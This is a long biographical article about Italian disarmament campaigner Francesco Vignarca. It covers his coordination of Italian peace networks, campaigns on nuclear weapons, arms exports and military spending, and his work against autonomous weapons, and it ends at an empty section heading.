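# Francesco Vignarca: Italian disarmament campaigner and campaigns coordinator of Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo

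## Background: from astrophysics and Catholic activism to disarmament

Francesco Vignarca is an Italian peace campaigner who has worked on disarmament for more than twenty years. Since 2020 he has been campaigns coordinator of the Italian Peace and Disarmament Network (Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo, or Rete Pace e Disarmo), which brings together more than 60 national organisations. From 2004 to 2020 he coordinated one of its two predecessors, Rete Italiana per il Disarmo (Rete Disarmo). He lobbies ministers and members of parliament, writes books and newspaper columns, and runs the Italian side of several international campaigns, including Stop Killer Robots and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

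In October 2025 the International Peace Bureau (IPB), an international federation of peace groups, elected Vignarca to its board at its three-yearly assembly in Barcelona. IPB lists seventeen ordinary board members, two co-presidents, four vice-presidents and a treasurer. His main work remains in Italy. In September 2026 he was promoting a signature drive for a law on nonviolent civil defence. He discussed the drive in a radio interview, which Pizzul (2026) posted as *Un'altra difesa è possibile* ("Another defence is possible").

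Most of Vignarca's work is in humanitarian disarmament, which seeks to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people rather than for strategic reasons. As a coordinator, he first worked on the arms trade, where the central text is Law 185/90, the 1990 Italian law that controls arms exports. He later worked on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention and which campaigners also call "killer robots".

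### Missionaries, Genoa and two degrees

Vignarca gave the fullest account of how he came to disarmament work in an English-language interview on 18 January 2023 with the political scientist Michal Onderco, who was collecting interviews with nuclear disarmament campaigners for later scholars to use. Almost everything known about his early activism comes from the transcript, the Wilson Center's *Interview with Francesco Vignarca* (2023).

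Vignarca told Onderco that he grew up in Catholic movements, among missionaries. At 18 he spent a summer working with them in Brazil, and he went back for two more. They were building what the transcript calls "recoveries" for hungry young people, probably from the Italian *ricoveri* (shelters). He gave no dates, but he said he was 16 when the Berlin Wall fell, so the first summer was in 1991 or 1992. He described his outlook as that of the Church's left wing and said it came from liberation theology. That movement, which developed in Latin America in the 1960s and 1970s, holds that Christians must side with the poor against the structures that keep them poor.

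The same outlook led him to join the protests against globalisation at the turn of the century. He disputes the usual "anti-globalisation" label because he sees the movement as having opposed only unjust globalisation. During the protests against the G8 summit in Genoa in July 2001, he handled communications for a regional organisation that took part, the first job he mentions that resembles his present one.

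Vignarca took a degree in astrophysics and then a two-year master's in local development, with a sociological focus. He has no doctorate. When Onderco supposed that he had a PhD in natural science, he answered by naming his two master's degrees. IPB and the Forum on the Arms Trade, which lists him among its experts, give the same two qualifications. Their profiles share so much wording that they probably draw on a single biography, so they are weak independent confirmation, though nothing contradicts them.

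For his second degree, Vignarca studied "decentralised cooperation", in which regions, provinces and towns run development projects abroad alongside those of the national government. He wrote his thesis on what the local authorities of Lombardy, the region around Milan, were doing in Cuba. The subject proved relevant two decades later, when he was asking Italian town councils to vote for nuclear disarmament. Vignarca told Onderco that this is ordinary in Italy. He attributed it to local authorities' long habit of working with Africa and South America, and to the example of Giorgio La Pira, a former mayor of Florence who held that cities carry some responsibility for international affairs. Foreigners tend to find the practice odd, since a town has no foreign policy.

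In 2004, the year he and others set up Rete Disarmo, BUR-Rizzoli published his book *Mercenari Spa* (roughly "Mercenaries Inc."), about private military companies, which sell services that armies once performed for themselves. A journal article of late 2005, *Guardando a Oriente / L'industria militare privata e i nuovi mercenari*, still described the rise of this industry as very important and little known, and noted that the press had mostly covered the companies that hire out armed men. Vignarca was therefore early to the subject, at least in Italian, and he still writes about the privatisation of war. Most of his later books are about public money and the arms business. They include *Il caro armato* (2009), written with Massimo Paolicelli, on the spending and waste of the Italian armed forces, and *Economia armata* ("Armed economy", 2011).

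### Numbers in a moral movement

Vignarca says his way of campaigning comes directly from his background in physics. He told Onderco that the Italian peace movement had always been strong because the country had both the Catholic Church and one of the largest Communist parties in the West. But he said the movement argued mainly on ethical grounds and lacked the technical expertise he saw in northern European organisations. He wanted to keep its mass support and add figures to its arguments.

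That description of the movement is a little oversimplified, because Italy already had disarmament experts. In the same interview, Vignarca credits the Unione degli Scienziati per il Disarmo, a union of scientists, with keeping the nuclear question alive when most of civil society had stopped paying attention. He says the scientists lacked the strength to campaign before a wide public. Archivio Disarmo, a research institute, belongs to his network. He can fairly claim the narrower innovation of combining research and mobilisation in the same organisation, and often in the same person.

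The clearest case for checking facts is an episode that Vignarca recounted as an admission of failure. During the 1990s, he said, everybody in Italy, including campaigners, believed that the Americans had removed their nuclear warheads from the country. In 2003 a former senator obtained documents that, together with the work of Hans Kristensen, a researcher who tracks nuclear arsenals, showed that warheads were still at the Aviano and Ghedi bases. The governments of the day had known this. Vignarca reckons that the movement lost eight or ten years this way. Its members were committed, but nobody had checked whether the warheads were gone.

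In a March 2021 article, *Perché l'industria degli armamenti non conviene al Paese*, Vignarca (2021) argued that producing weapons benefits no one, even economically. He also complained that a government concession had let arms factories decide for themselves whether to stay open while Italy was closing down for Covid-19. Vignarca wanted to debate the arms trade on economic grounds. Readers who think the trade morally acceptable can dismiss a moral argument against it, but they need figures to answer the claim that it is a poor use of the country's money.

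By his account, this approach got him taken seriously in parliament. He recalled that when he first gave evidence there, someone told him he did not belong because he was talking about disarmament in the defence committee. That never happened again, he said, because it soon became clear that he knew the subject "far better than the MPs". They continued to disagree with him, which he regards as normal democratic debate.

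This is Vignarca's own account, told years afterwards, without a date or the name of anyone present. The profiles by IPB and the Forum on the Arms Trade mention numerous parliamentary hearings, so the setting is plausible, but they don't cover this exchange or why the tone changed. Elsewhere in the interview he complained that the Italian parliament gives hearings to people who know nothing about the issue while ignoring those who have researched it. If he is right, repeated invitations are poor evidence of expertise, but they do suggest that politicians came to treat him as a normal participant.

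His second measure was press coverage. The network counted more than 1,100 citations of its work in Italian media in 2022, about three a day, and he stressed that journalists came to it for data as well as opinions. He acknowledged that the war in Ukraine made the year exceptional. The total also does not separate articles that used the network's figures, which would support his claim, from those that only quoted its criticism of the government.

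### Security without deterrence

Vignarca uses the figures to support a position that is fundamentally moral and political. He describes his network as nonviolent, which he considers a stronger commitment than being for peace. He places it in the political tradition of Gandhi, Martin Luther King and Aldo Capitini, the Italian philosopher of nonviolence. He believes that relations between states should follow the same rule as relations between people.

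He therefore sees security as something that countries can only have together. He gives the example of Milan, where he feels safe because he knows that the vast majority of people around him will not attack him, not because of his own strength. In his view, a state that seeks safety by being stronger than its neighbours ends up with worse security, since its strength can make it a target. He told Onderco that a report on common security, which he attributed to the Olof Palme foundation, expresses the same view.

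Deterrence is the opposite policy, in which a state prevents attack by threatening a response that no attacker would accept. Vignarca compares all deterrence, conventional and nuclear, to the protection that the mafia provides. People under a mafia boss may feel secure, and may even be safe for a time, but their safety depends on violence and on staying on the right side of whoever is strongest, and either can change. In a community that lives by the law, safety does not depend on the boss's favour.

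He used a similar image for the war in Ukraine. When Onderco asked whether the war showed deterrence succeeding or failing, Vignarca said it showed deterrence failing. He said Vladimir Putin was using nuclear weapons like a mobster with a gun, and that the threat allowed him to do what the world would not have tolerated from anyone else. A defender of deterrence would point out that Russia and NATO have avoided fighting each other directly. The two views are compatible, because nuclear weapons may keep the powers that own them from attacking one another and also shield an owner that attacks somebody else. Vignarca emphasizes the second effect.

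The comparison with Milan is more open to objection. People there trust strangers partly because police and courts enforce the law, and no such authority exists above states. Vignarca does not really dispute this. He said his first choice would be to change the global system into the "world democracy" that the United Nations Charter envisages, after which nuclear disarmament would follow naturally. Shared security as he describes it is therefore a goal, and it leaves open what a threatened country should do in the meantime.

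Part of his answer to that is the proposed civil defence law. Since 2014 he has helped to coordinate the campaign Un'altra difesa è possibile, which calls for the state to recognise and set up an unarmed, nonviolent form of defence beside the military one. He sees this as unfinished work. Italians won the right to refuse military service, first as a concession in 1972 and then as a full right in the 1990s. He told Onderco that the movement then thought its work was done and failed to obtain a public body to develop nonviolent defence. In *La vera sicurezza non può nascere dalle armi*, an opinion piece published in Domani on 7 September 2026, he discussed a question he says pacifists hear all the time: what would you do instead? He called it a rhetorical trap, because it expects pacifists to solve the world's conflicts in a sentence while those who choose weapons need only say they are necessary.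 His complaint about the burden of proof is fair, but the question still deserves a reply, and the proposed law is an attempt at one.

He makes two further arguments against nuclear weapons. The first is that even a very small chance of something going wrong with them is unacceptable, because the damage would be so great. War and peace are not a hard science, he said, and there is always something that nobody can control. He predicts that in fifty years there will be no nuclear weapons, either because governments have given them up or because someone has used them. His second argument is that nuclear weapons are unjust, because they allow a handful of countries to set themselves above the rest. His example was the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who he said hold their seats because they lawfully possess the bomb. This is mistaken, since governments signed the UN Charter,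 with its five permanent seats, in June 1945, some weeks before the first nuclear test. His broader point about status still holds, and regional powers that pursue the bomb to gain influence would have been better examples.

Onderco asked Vignarca about a world that had got rid of nuclear weapons by relying on precise conventional missiles able to strike quickly anywhere. By Vignarca's own reasoning, this would still be deterrence, and he said it would not solve the problem of security. But because he considers nuclear weapons too great a menace, he would accept it "as an intermediate step" and go on campaigning against the threats that remained. Onderco then raised the view of Chris Ford, a former American official, that relations between states must change fundamentally before disarmament can be discussed. Vignarca agreed that this was one possible route, and the one he would prefer, but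 he was unwilling to make disarmament wait for it.

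## Coordinating the Italian disarmament networks, 2004 to today

Rete Disarmo began in 2004 by working only on the arms trade. Its members took part in Control Arms, an international campaign for a treaty on weapons sales. Vignarca (2022) recalled in *Ma il pacifismo non si ferma mai*, an article for the newspaper La Stampa, that 45,000 Italians had lent their faces to the appeal. The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013. By then the network had also taken up military spending and nuclear weapons.

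### How the network runs

In a January 2023 interview for the Wilson Center, Vignarca said the network had more than 60 member organisations and a budget of about 50,000 euros a year, half of which was his salary. The secretariat consisted of Vignarca and one colleague in Verona, while he thought PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, had about 90 staff. He reported 1,100 media citations for 2022.

Each member organisation appoints its own delegate, so Vignarca does not choose the people he works with. He has no say, for example, when ARCI, a national federation of social and cultural clubs, changes its president and head of peace work. He can look for people inside the organisations who already care about a subject and help them become experts in it. He gave the example of Lisa Clark, a former co-president of the International Peace Bureau, who helps coordinate the nuclear campaign whatever post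 she holds.

The delegates meet once a month and go through all the campaigns. Under what Vignarca calls "the deal", every member supports every campaign, even those it does not work on. A campaign on nuclear weapons can therefore use the local branches of ARCI and ACLI, the Catholic workers' association, which he says have hundreds of thousands of members between them.

Vignarca does the research, press work and lobbying, and the members do most of the rest. When the network held a peace rally in Rome during the war in Ukraine, the trade union confederation CGIL rented the stage and handled much of the organisation. Vignarca estimated the crowd at more than 100,000. They divided the work in the same way in June 2025, before a NATO summit. In Fisac Cgil's *In piazza contro la guerra globale*, a union report on a march against rearmament, Vignarca explained the demands and the CGIL announced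 that it would take part.

The small budget is partly deliberate. Vignarca told Onderco that the founders decided against building another large association because the members would then have left disarmament to it. He would like a staff like PAX's but prefers a system that makes the members do the work. But an organisation can join without its people noticing. He admitted that nobody should assume the members of 60 organisations know about nuclear disarmament, and he spends much of his time explaining the campaigns to local groups. The network also depends heavily on him, since no one else appears to have the job of following every campaign full time.

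Vignarca (2022), in *L'unità si fa con un'agenda concreta*, defended this loose structure against the complaint that the Italian peace movement had fallen apart. He wrote that the movement was more effective than when it got more media attention and seemed united under a single name, a unity he considered superficial. He credited a better method, in which campaigners bring politicians specific proposals and advance step by step. That page gives no measure of the improvement, so the nuclear campaign described below is a better test of the method.

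### The merger of 2020

On 21 September 2020, the International Day of Peace, Rete Disarmo merged with Rete della Pace (the Peace Network), which dated from 2014. *L'unione fa la forza* (2020), the founding statement of Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo, describes the merger as a further stage in the members' existing work together and rejects the idea of a "cold fusion" from above.

Their membership lists support this. Rete Disarmo had about two dozen members, and almost half of them, including ACLI, ARCI and the research institute Archivio Disarmo, already belonged to Rete della Pace. Rete della Pace had about 60 members, including many local peace groups and student unions. Rete Disarmo also brought in the metalworkers' union FIM-Cisl and Catholic groups such as Pax Christi. Another metalworkers' union, FIOM-Cgil, already belonged to both networks. The two unions' membership is notable because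 metalworkers' unions also represent people who make weapons.

The members said they joined forces because the strongest arms race ever was under way while the UN and the European Union were losing authority. They feared that war would again become central to international relations and might lead to a new global conflict. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine seventeen months later. The members also wanted to challenge Italian economic policy, which in their view had favoured the arms industry for decades.

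The new network took over the campaigns the two groups had been running together. Most concerned weapons, including the bombs sold for the war in Yemen, the F-35 fighter, nuclear arms, explosive weapons and, through Stop Killer Robots, autonomous weapons. Others dealt with the reception of migrants and peace between Israelis and Palestinians, so Vignarca's organisation was now a broad peace network.

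His title changed from national coordinator to campaigns coordinator, according to IPB and the Forum on the Arms Trade. The founding statement names no overall head. It lists telephone numbers for the secretariat, Vignarca (from Rete Disarmo) and Sergio Bassoli (from Rete della Pace).

The pandemic delayed the first national assembly, which was held in Rome in September 2021. *Basta profitti armati, riconvertiamo l'Europa in potenza di pace* (2021), an article for the occasion, puts the membership at more than 70 associations and unions. Vignarca's later figure of more than 60 refers to national organisations, which may explain the difference.

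### The campaign for the nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt in July 2017, bans its members from possessing nuclear weapons or hosting those of another state. Italy did not take part in the negotiations. To comply, it would have to remove the American warheads it hosts at Aviano and Ghedi under NATO's nuclear sharing system.

Vignarca and his colleagues began with a domestic proposal. In 2007, campaigners proposed a bill to make Italy a nuclear-free zone, using a rule that lets 50,000 voters put a bill before parliament. The bill failed. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) later gave them a more definite goal. Vignarca told Onderco that journalists paid more attention to an event in Milan once it was part of treaty negotiations.

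The network sought support from town councils and parliament at the same time. By Vignarca's count, more than 400 local authorities passed resolutions in the lead-up to the treaty negotiations. In 2017 more than 214 members of parliament, over a fifth of the 945 elected members at the time, signed ICAN's pledge to work for the treaty.

In the next parliament, elected in 2018, the number of pledges fell to zero. Each pledge committed only one politician, and the campaign had evidently not won over the parties that choose the next candidates. The council resolutions remained, but most councils had voted before ICAN launched its Cities Appeal, the international list of towns that support the treaty, so few Italian towns appeared on it. In January 2023 Vignarca was asking councils to vote again and preparing a letter to a new set of MPs.

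Italy has still not joined the treaty. Onderco asked Vignarca whether 400 resolutions counted as a success, given that the government had ignored them. Vignarca said he saw the positive side, partly because he is an optimist and partly because he had never expected the government to follow the towns. The aim was to get councils to discuss nuclear weapons so that local parties and newspapers would discuss them too. He said an interview in a national daily does not reach most people, but many read the local paper for the football results and will notice what their town is debating.

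This is a sensible way to reach people who ignore national politics, but it makes failure hard to recognise. If the goal is discussion, every council debate is a success, whatever the government does. A better measure would be whether the public learned anything. Vignarca cited polls conducted with ICAN in which most Italians supported the treaty but only about half knew the campaign's most basic fact, that there were warheads at Ghedi and Aviano. Without comparable polls from before the council debates, nobody can tell whether the debates helped.

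Vignarca credits Pope Francis, who condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons, with much of the public attention to the issue. The Pope's position opened diocesan newspapers to the network's articles and made the campaigners harder to dismiss as Marxists. Senza Atomica, a Buddhist-backed campaign that works with the network, drew 300,000 people to an exhibition on nuclear disarmament, according to Vignarca. He called his network "the nuclear disarmament campaign in Italy" and described the groups outside it as a few old remnants of the 1970s with no access to the media, though those groups might disagree.

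He also defends the treaty as a norm. Drawing on his reading in medieval history, he said that for the Lombards the law already existed and a judge brought it to light, while in the Latin tradition people can change the world by writing laws. He leans towards the Latin view, and argued that declarations of rights mattered even when governments failed to carry them out. But he thinks the treaty will remain only an ethical declaration unless someone works out how to store dismantled warheads and how countries can check on one another.

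In Italy the norm has not changed the government's position. Pressenza, a news agency that covers peace and nonviolence, reported an official reply in which the government fully endorsed NATO's nuclear deterrence and acknowledged Italy's part in nuclear sharing. Vignarca considered the acknowledgement politically significant, and it is an advance on the secrecy of the 1990s. He also complained that parliament and the country had never seriously debated the policy. That complaint fits poorly with his claim for the council votes, since any debates the towns may have had did not lead to a national one.

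Vignarca judges the campaign more strictly. He told Onderco that its only successes so far were helping to bring about the treaty and drawing more attention to the issue, and that the first real success would be removing the warheads from Italy. He hoped this could happen within ten years, as part of a wider end to nuclear sharing in Europe, but warned that it would not happen if Russia put warheads in Belarus. Vladimir Putin announced a plan to do that two months later, in March 2023. By Vignarca's reasoning, the goal has moved further away. The campaign has built local support that it can use again, which can fairly be called "progress", but it has not changed Italian policy.

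He also made the case for a ban in a book, *Disarmo nucleare* (2023).

### Arms exports and military spending

Law 185/90 restricts arms exports to countries at war, and the network cited it to oppose the sale of Italian-made bombs to Saudi Arabia, which was leading the air war in Yemen. In January 2021 Giuseppe Conte's government revoked licences to export bombs and missiles to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 Giorgia Meloni's government lifted the restrictions, arguing that the risk to civilians in Yemen had fallen.

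The campaign against the F-35 also won a concession in 2012, when Italy cut its planned order from 131 aircraft to 90, though the debt crisis was forcing savings anyway. The order has since risen to 115, at a cost of more than 20 billion euros, according to Mil€x (2026), the spending observatory that Vignarca founded with the journalist Enrico Piovesana in 2017.

Sky TG24's *Manovra 2027, l'analisi* (2026) reported on 6 November that Mil€x estimates military spending will rise 18 per cent in a year and pass 40 billion euros for the first time in 2027. The government justifies its defence investment by citing the threat from hackers, but Cavalli (2026) countered in *Spese militari, tra riarmo e cyberdifesa* that Mil€x had found funding for four defence cyber programmes will fall from 70 to 50 million euros a year.

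The government and Mil€x also disagree about current military spending. NATO, using Italian defence ministry figures, puts it at 2.01 per cent of GDP. Mil€x puts it at about 1.5 per cent and attributes the difference largely to reclassified items such as pensions and police work. Osservatorio sui Conti Pubblici Italiani's *Maggiori spese NATO dell'Italia e riclassificazioni* (2026), an analysis by a university research group, gives Mil€x some outside support by noting that the government never clarified its criteria. Because Mil€x's figure is lower than the official one, the campaigners can hardly be accused of inflating spending in this case.

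Vignarca's books include *Armi, un affare di Stato* (2012), written with Duccio Facchini and Michele Sasso, and *F-35. L'aereo più pazzo del mondo* ("The craziest plane in the world").

### Ministers and think tanks

Vignarca told Onderco that he could get a meeting with any relevant politician within a week. A few minutes earlier, he had said that he never managed to meet Roberta Pinotti or Lorenzo Guerini, defence ministers from the centre-left Partito Democratico. Between them, they held the post for more than seven of the nine years before the interview. His claim was plainly not true of the defence minister for most of that time, though it may be true of members of parliament and officials.

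He had more success with the right. He met Ignazio La Russa, defence minister under Silvio Berlusconi, and has a direct personal relationship with Guido Crosetto, Meloni's defence minister, that began years earlier when they argued over the F-35. He attributes the difference to the Partito Democratico's wish to look reliable to foreign allies. He says the party criticised military spending in opposition but kept its distance from campaigners once in government. He says Federica Mogherini, whom he already knew, also drew away after she became a minister, perhaps for the sake of her career. These are his impressions, and the ministers may have had other reasons.

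Vignarca's access to ministers has not obviously brought results. The government revoked the Yemen licences when the defence minister was Guerini, who would not meet him, and restored the trade when it was Crosetto. The foreign ministry is mainly responsible for export licences, so the comparison proves little about either man, but it suggests that a friendly minister is less useful than a favourable majority in parliament.

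Vignarca described "mutual distrust" between his network and the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), a foreign policy think tank in Rome, some of it stemming from personal quarrels. He thinks IAI has good researchers but is too close to the military industry, though perhaps not on nuclear questions. He believes IAI sees his network as politically partisan, which he denies, saying it has criticised every government. Criticising every government shows independence from parties, but a campaigning network is still not a neutral source on defence, and IAI could reasonably take that into account when reading its research.

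Mil€x has since complained more broadly about opaque payments to foundations and think tanks, and reports that parliament has enacted none of the safeguards it proposed in 2021. Vignarca says relations with universities have improved. Doctoral students now come to the network for material, and he works more with academics who study defence policy.

### Climate and civil defence in 2026

Vignarca's latest book, *Disarmo climatico* ("Climate disarmament"), came out in 2026 from the environmental publisher Edizioni Ambiente. Its title combines two concerns that had already appeared together in the network's 2020 founding statement, which listed climate change among the damage done by recent policy.

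His main campaign of the year was the signature drive for a department of unarmed, nonviolent civil defence. The network ran it with Sbilanciamoci!, a coalition that campaigns on public spending, and with the national conference of civilian service organisations. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Action Day for the campaign “Another defense is possible”, May 15th 2026* (2026), the promoters want to give practical effect to Article 11 of the constitution, in which Italy rejects war as a means of settling international disputes. In his September article for Domani, Vignarca complained that people would rather discuss a caricature of pacifism than an institution the state could build.

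Later that month the promoters delivered more than 57,000 signatures to the Senate, according to Il Fatto Quotidiano's *57mila firme per una difesa non armata* (2026). That is enough to put the bill before parliament. The network's earlier bill on the same subject also gathered more than 50,000 signatures, but in February 2022 Vignarca was still waiting for parliament to discuss it. The promoters are now pressing the parties to set a date for a debate.

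## How autonomous weapons entered his agenda

Vignarca had been coordinating Rete Disarmo for nine years when autonomous weapons became part of his job. In April 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations launched Stop Killer Robots in London to seek a treaty banning such weapons. By November Rete Disarmo was running the campaign in Italy, with operational and technical support from the Italian campaign against landmines. These details come from *Note sulla campagna "Stop Killer Robots"* (2013), an unsigned briefing that Rete Italiana per il Disarmo issued that month. As coordinator, Vignarca probably contributed to it, but it is the network's text and cannot be quoted as his.

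### An imported campaign

The UN adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, Rete Disarmo's first cause, in the same month that Stop Killer Robots began. By then the network had spent nine years bringing an international campaign's demands to Italian politicians, though nothing shows that it was looking for a new cause. The briefing proposed national moratoria as a first step towards a treaty, so the network could start asking for one in Rome straight away.

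The coalition was also familiar to the network. Several member organisations had already worked together for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and the briefing quotes Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her part in the landmine campaign. Those humanitarian disarmament campaigns had obtained treaties over the objections of the main military powers. The founders of Stop Killer Robots used the same method but applied it earlier. Vignarca explained the difference in a December 2023 speech at Sapienza University in Rome, which appears in IRIAD Review's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2024). He said campaigners had always tried to ban weapons after they had done their damage, and this time they were acting in advance. He knew of one precedent, the ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed in 1995.

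The network was campaigning against fully autonomous weapons before they existed, as it acknowledged in 2013. Armed drones were already in use, and the briefing described them as the "preamble" to autonomous weapons. It cited Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which had recently accused the United States of using drones without restraint in Pakistan and Yemen and of possible war crimes. The network's main complaint was that there were no proper rules for drones and that the United States kept its drone operations secret.

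The civilians killed by drones in Pakistan are an awkward example for a warning about machines making decisions, because a person flies an armed drone remotely and decides when to fire. In his Sapienza speech, Vignarca gave a better reason for starting with drones. He asked the audience to imagine a man who says goodbye to his wife and children in the morning, goes to work at a base in Las Vegas and attacks a target in Pakistan with a joystick. Deploying an air force unit would cost far more, and the public would notice. A drone strike is therefore an easier decision for a politician, and Vignarca expected autonomous weapons to make it easier still. In the speech, he went straight from this point to the launch of the campaign in 2013.

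He may have tidied the story in hindsight, but the briefing already contains an early form of the argument that countries may go to war more readily if they expect to lose fewer soldiers. Its figures complicate that argument, because drone strikes, apparently those in Pakistan, fell from 117 in 2010 to a little over 20 in 2013. Still, a cheap and discreet weapon can make attacks easier to order even if the number of attacks doesn't rise every year.

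### Parliament and the scientists, 2017 to 2019

The Italian parliament first took up autonomous weapons in December 2017, when the MP Stefano Quintarelli proposed a motion for a ban. MPs approved vaguer texts instead, according to *Killer robots* (2018) by USPID, the Italian scientists' union for disarmament. The document is the programme for a seminar that USPID and Rete Disarmo organised in Rome on 5 July 2018 to reopen the question. It does not connect Vignarca with the motion.

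At the seminar he was due to discuss what position Italy would take with three members of parliament: Luca Frusone of the Five Star Movement, Erasmo Palazzotto of the left-wing Liberi e Uguali and, if she accepted the invitation, Lia Quartapelle of the Partito Democratico. Frusone was the most useful of the three because his party had entered government a month earlier. By then, twenty-six countries had asked for a ban. Italy had opposed one, saying that any general limit on the technology would be "premature" and that existing humanitarian law was enough to judge each weapon case by case.

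Archivio Disarmo, which helped with the seminar, joined the international coalition the same year. It already belonged to Rete Disarmo, so its entry brought in few new people, but it gave the coalition a research body in Italy. In a 2026 interview with Il Sole 24 Ore (*Intervista Il Sole24Ore a Fabrizio Battistelli*), the institute's president, Fabrizio Battistelli, described its contribution as mainly research, data and analysis.

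The campaigners wanted governments to adopt a treaty by the end of 2019, according to Arci's *Stop Killer Robots* (2018). Governments were discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. The next meeting would run from 25 to 29 March 2019, and in Italy the network prepared for it with an opinion poll and an appeal.

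Archivio Disarmo published the poll on 14 March 2019 as *L'opinione pubblica italiana e le armi autonome*. Demetra, a Venice company, had asked 1,000 adults in February, half by telephone and half online, whether they were for or against "autonomous weapons" able to operate alone on the battlefield. Because the question did not mention a treaty, the answers could not show how many Italians wanted a ban. The institute has kept polling on the subject, and *Intelligenza artificiale vs intelligenza popolare* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) reports that a representative sample of Italians expressed concern.

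Vignarca was one of four promoters of Rete Italiana per il Disarmo's appeal, the *Appello dei ricercatori di intelligenza artificiale, robotica e informatica e discipline collegate*, and the only one without a research post. The others were Daniele Amoroso, who taught law at the University of Cagliari; Diego Latella, who worked on computing at Italy's National Research Council; and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science at the University of Naples Federico II. Amoroso and Tamburrini also belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics. Its chairman, the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, had persuaded Human Rights Watch to launch Stop Killer Robots. Researchers who wanted to sign the appeal wrote to Rete Disarmo's secretariat.

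The appeal's wording is friendly to the government. It opens by welcoming national strategies for artificial intelligence and lists national defence among the fields the technology could improve. A researcher could sign it without objecting to military work in general. The promoters asked government and parliament to take a firm stand against autonomous weapons, at home and in international talks, beginning with the March meeting. They also wanted Italy to join the states and parliaments that already supported a binding treaty to ban these weapons. That would have reversed Italy's existing policy.

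The network does not seem to have published the number of signatures, and the government does not seem to have published a reply. An international open letter by researchers in the same fields had drawn more than 30,000 signatures in 2015. Campaigners usually advertise a large number, so the Italian total may have been modest. Italy later changed its position, and by March 2024 its Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament supported banning systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating the others. But that was five years and several governments after the appeal, and there is no evidence that the appeal influenced the change.

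The scientists have since gained some government support. The foreign ministry funded *Lo stato dell'Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione* (Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues, September 2025), which examined military AI and the prospects for regulating it. Latella was also in the research group. Vignarca openly relies on such experts. At Sapienza he said he always found it easier to speak after Tamburrini, who explained everything so clearly that Vignarca could simply use the professor's human intelligence. He does his own research on military spending, but on autonomous weapons he is mainly an organiser and advocate.

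### The G7 proposal

Vignarca gave the Sapienza speech on 6 December 2023, at a round table that Archivio Disarmo organised with the university's physics and social science departments. The event was held for the book *Dai droni alle armi autonome* ("From drones to autonomous weapons"). The 2013 briefing had also moved from drones to autonomous weapons. A month before the round table, a UN committee had adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Vignarca's network called the vote a major step forward in a statement carried by Atlas of Wars.

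Near the end, Vignarca spoke again and proposed adding autonomous weapons to the requests of a civil society working group for the G7, which Italy would chair in 2024. The group would cover common security, peace and nuclear disarmament, and had grown out of one the year before that covered only nuclear disarmament. Battistelli, who was chairing, asked whether the government would be willing to listen, then told the audience to remove the question mark.

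Vignarca was well placed to follow this up because he was one of the working group's two coordinators, with Emily Molinari of the International Peace Bureau. The group belonged to Civil 7 (C7), the official channel through which civil society organisations address the G7. The bureau's *C7 Policy Recommendations* lists the bureau and Vignarca's network as the chapter's authors for the group.

His proposal only partly succeeded. In its final communiqué, Civil 7 (2024) urged the G7 to expand treaties on new military technologies, including artificial intelligence, cyber warfare, space weapons and drones. Autonomous weapons appear by name only in an endnote, which lists them with drones, opaque algorithms, disinformation and social media as problems that require international cooperation. The note calls the shift of decisions from people to machines worrying. It includes no call for a ban or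 for meaningful human control, the standard campaigners want in law, which would require a person to keep real control over the choice of targets and the use of force.

Vignarca's quotation in the communiqué is about military spending. More than 700 organisations took part in the C7 and wrote its texts collectively, so he could not simply insert what he wanted. But nuclear weapons got their own heading and three recommendations, while autonomous weapons appear only in the notes. As a coordinator, Vignarca might have got autonomous weapons into the main text if he had thought them equally pressing.

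### One campaign among six

The rest of his work has similar priorities. Civil 7's profile of Vignarca lists six international campaigns, including Stop Killer Robots, in which he works as an expert and coordinator for the Italian branches. Another, the European Forum on Armed Drones, covers a related subject, and the other four deal with the arms trade, nuclear weapons and military spending. The profile also lists his fields of work and the subjects of his books, and neither list includes autonomous weapons.

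His recorded work on autonomous weapons took place mostly around international meetings, although some work in between may have gone unrecorded. His known contacts with parliament on the subject were at seminars and public meetings rather than committee hearings. The campaign has nothing comparable to the council resolutions and parliamentary pledges supporting the nuclear ban treaty. Archivio Disarmo also does some of the lobbying. Battistelli told Il Sole 24 Ore that the institute had given a peace prize to Peter Asaro, the international campaign's vice-chair, and had taken him to meet President Sergio Mattarella. Autonomous weapons have thus been a small but lasting part of Vignarca's work, well behind arms exports, military spending and nuclear weapons.

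### The Senate meeting of January 2026

On 15 January 2026 Rete Pace e Disarmo and Archivio Disarmo raised the subject at a public meeting in the Senate, hosted by Tino Magni, a senator from the left-wing opposition. According to Archivio Disarmo's press release *Killer robots, oggi al Senato l'incontro per fermare le armi autonome letali* (2026), they wanted to revive the political debate in Italy, involve members of parliament from every group, and get Italy to play an active part in future international negotiations. A CCW review conference was due in Geneva that November.

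Giorgio Parisi, who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics and had also spoken at Sapienza, pointed to the drones used every day in Ukraine as a sign of where war was heading. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, asked for formal negotiations with a definite timetable. Riccardo Noury spoke for Amnesty International Italy and Tommaso Natoli for the Italian Red Cross. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, a former head of the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, warned against combining nuclear weapons with artificial intelligence, and Marco Carlizzi of the ethical fund manager Etica Sgr talked about investors' responsibilities. Battistelli and Vignarca represented the organisers, and Vignarca urged people working for peace to help build rules that guarantee meaningful human control.

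The list resembles the alliances of the nuclear campaign, which also had support from the Church. Politicians were less prominent than at the 2018 seminar, for which the organisers had scheduled speakers from three parties. The press release quotes eight people, none of them a member of parliament. Other members of parliament may have attended, but the organisers named only Magni.

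## His case for rules on autonomous weapons, and how it has fared

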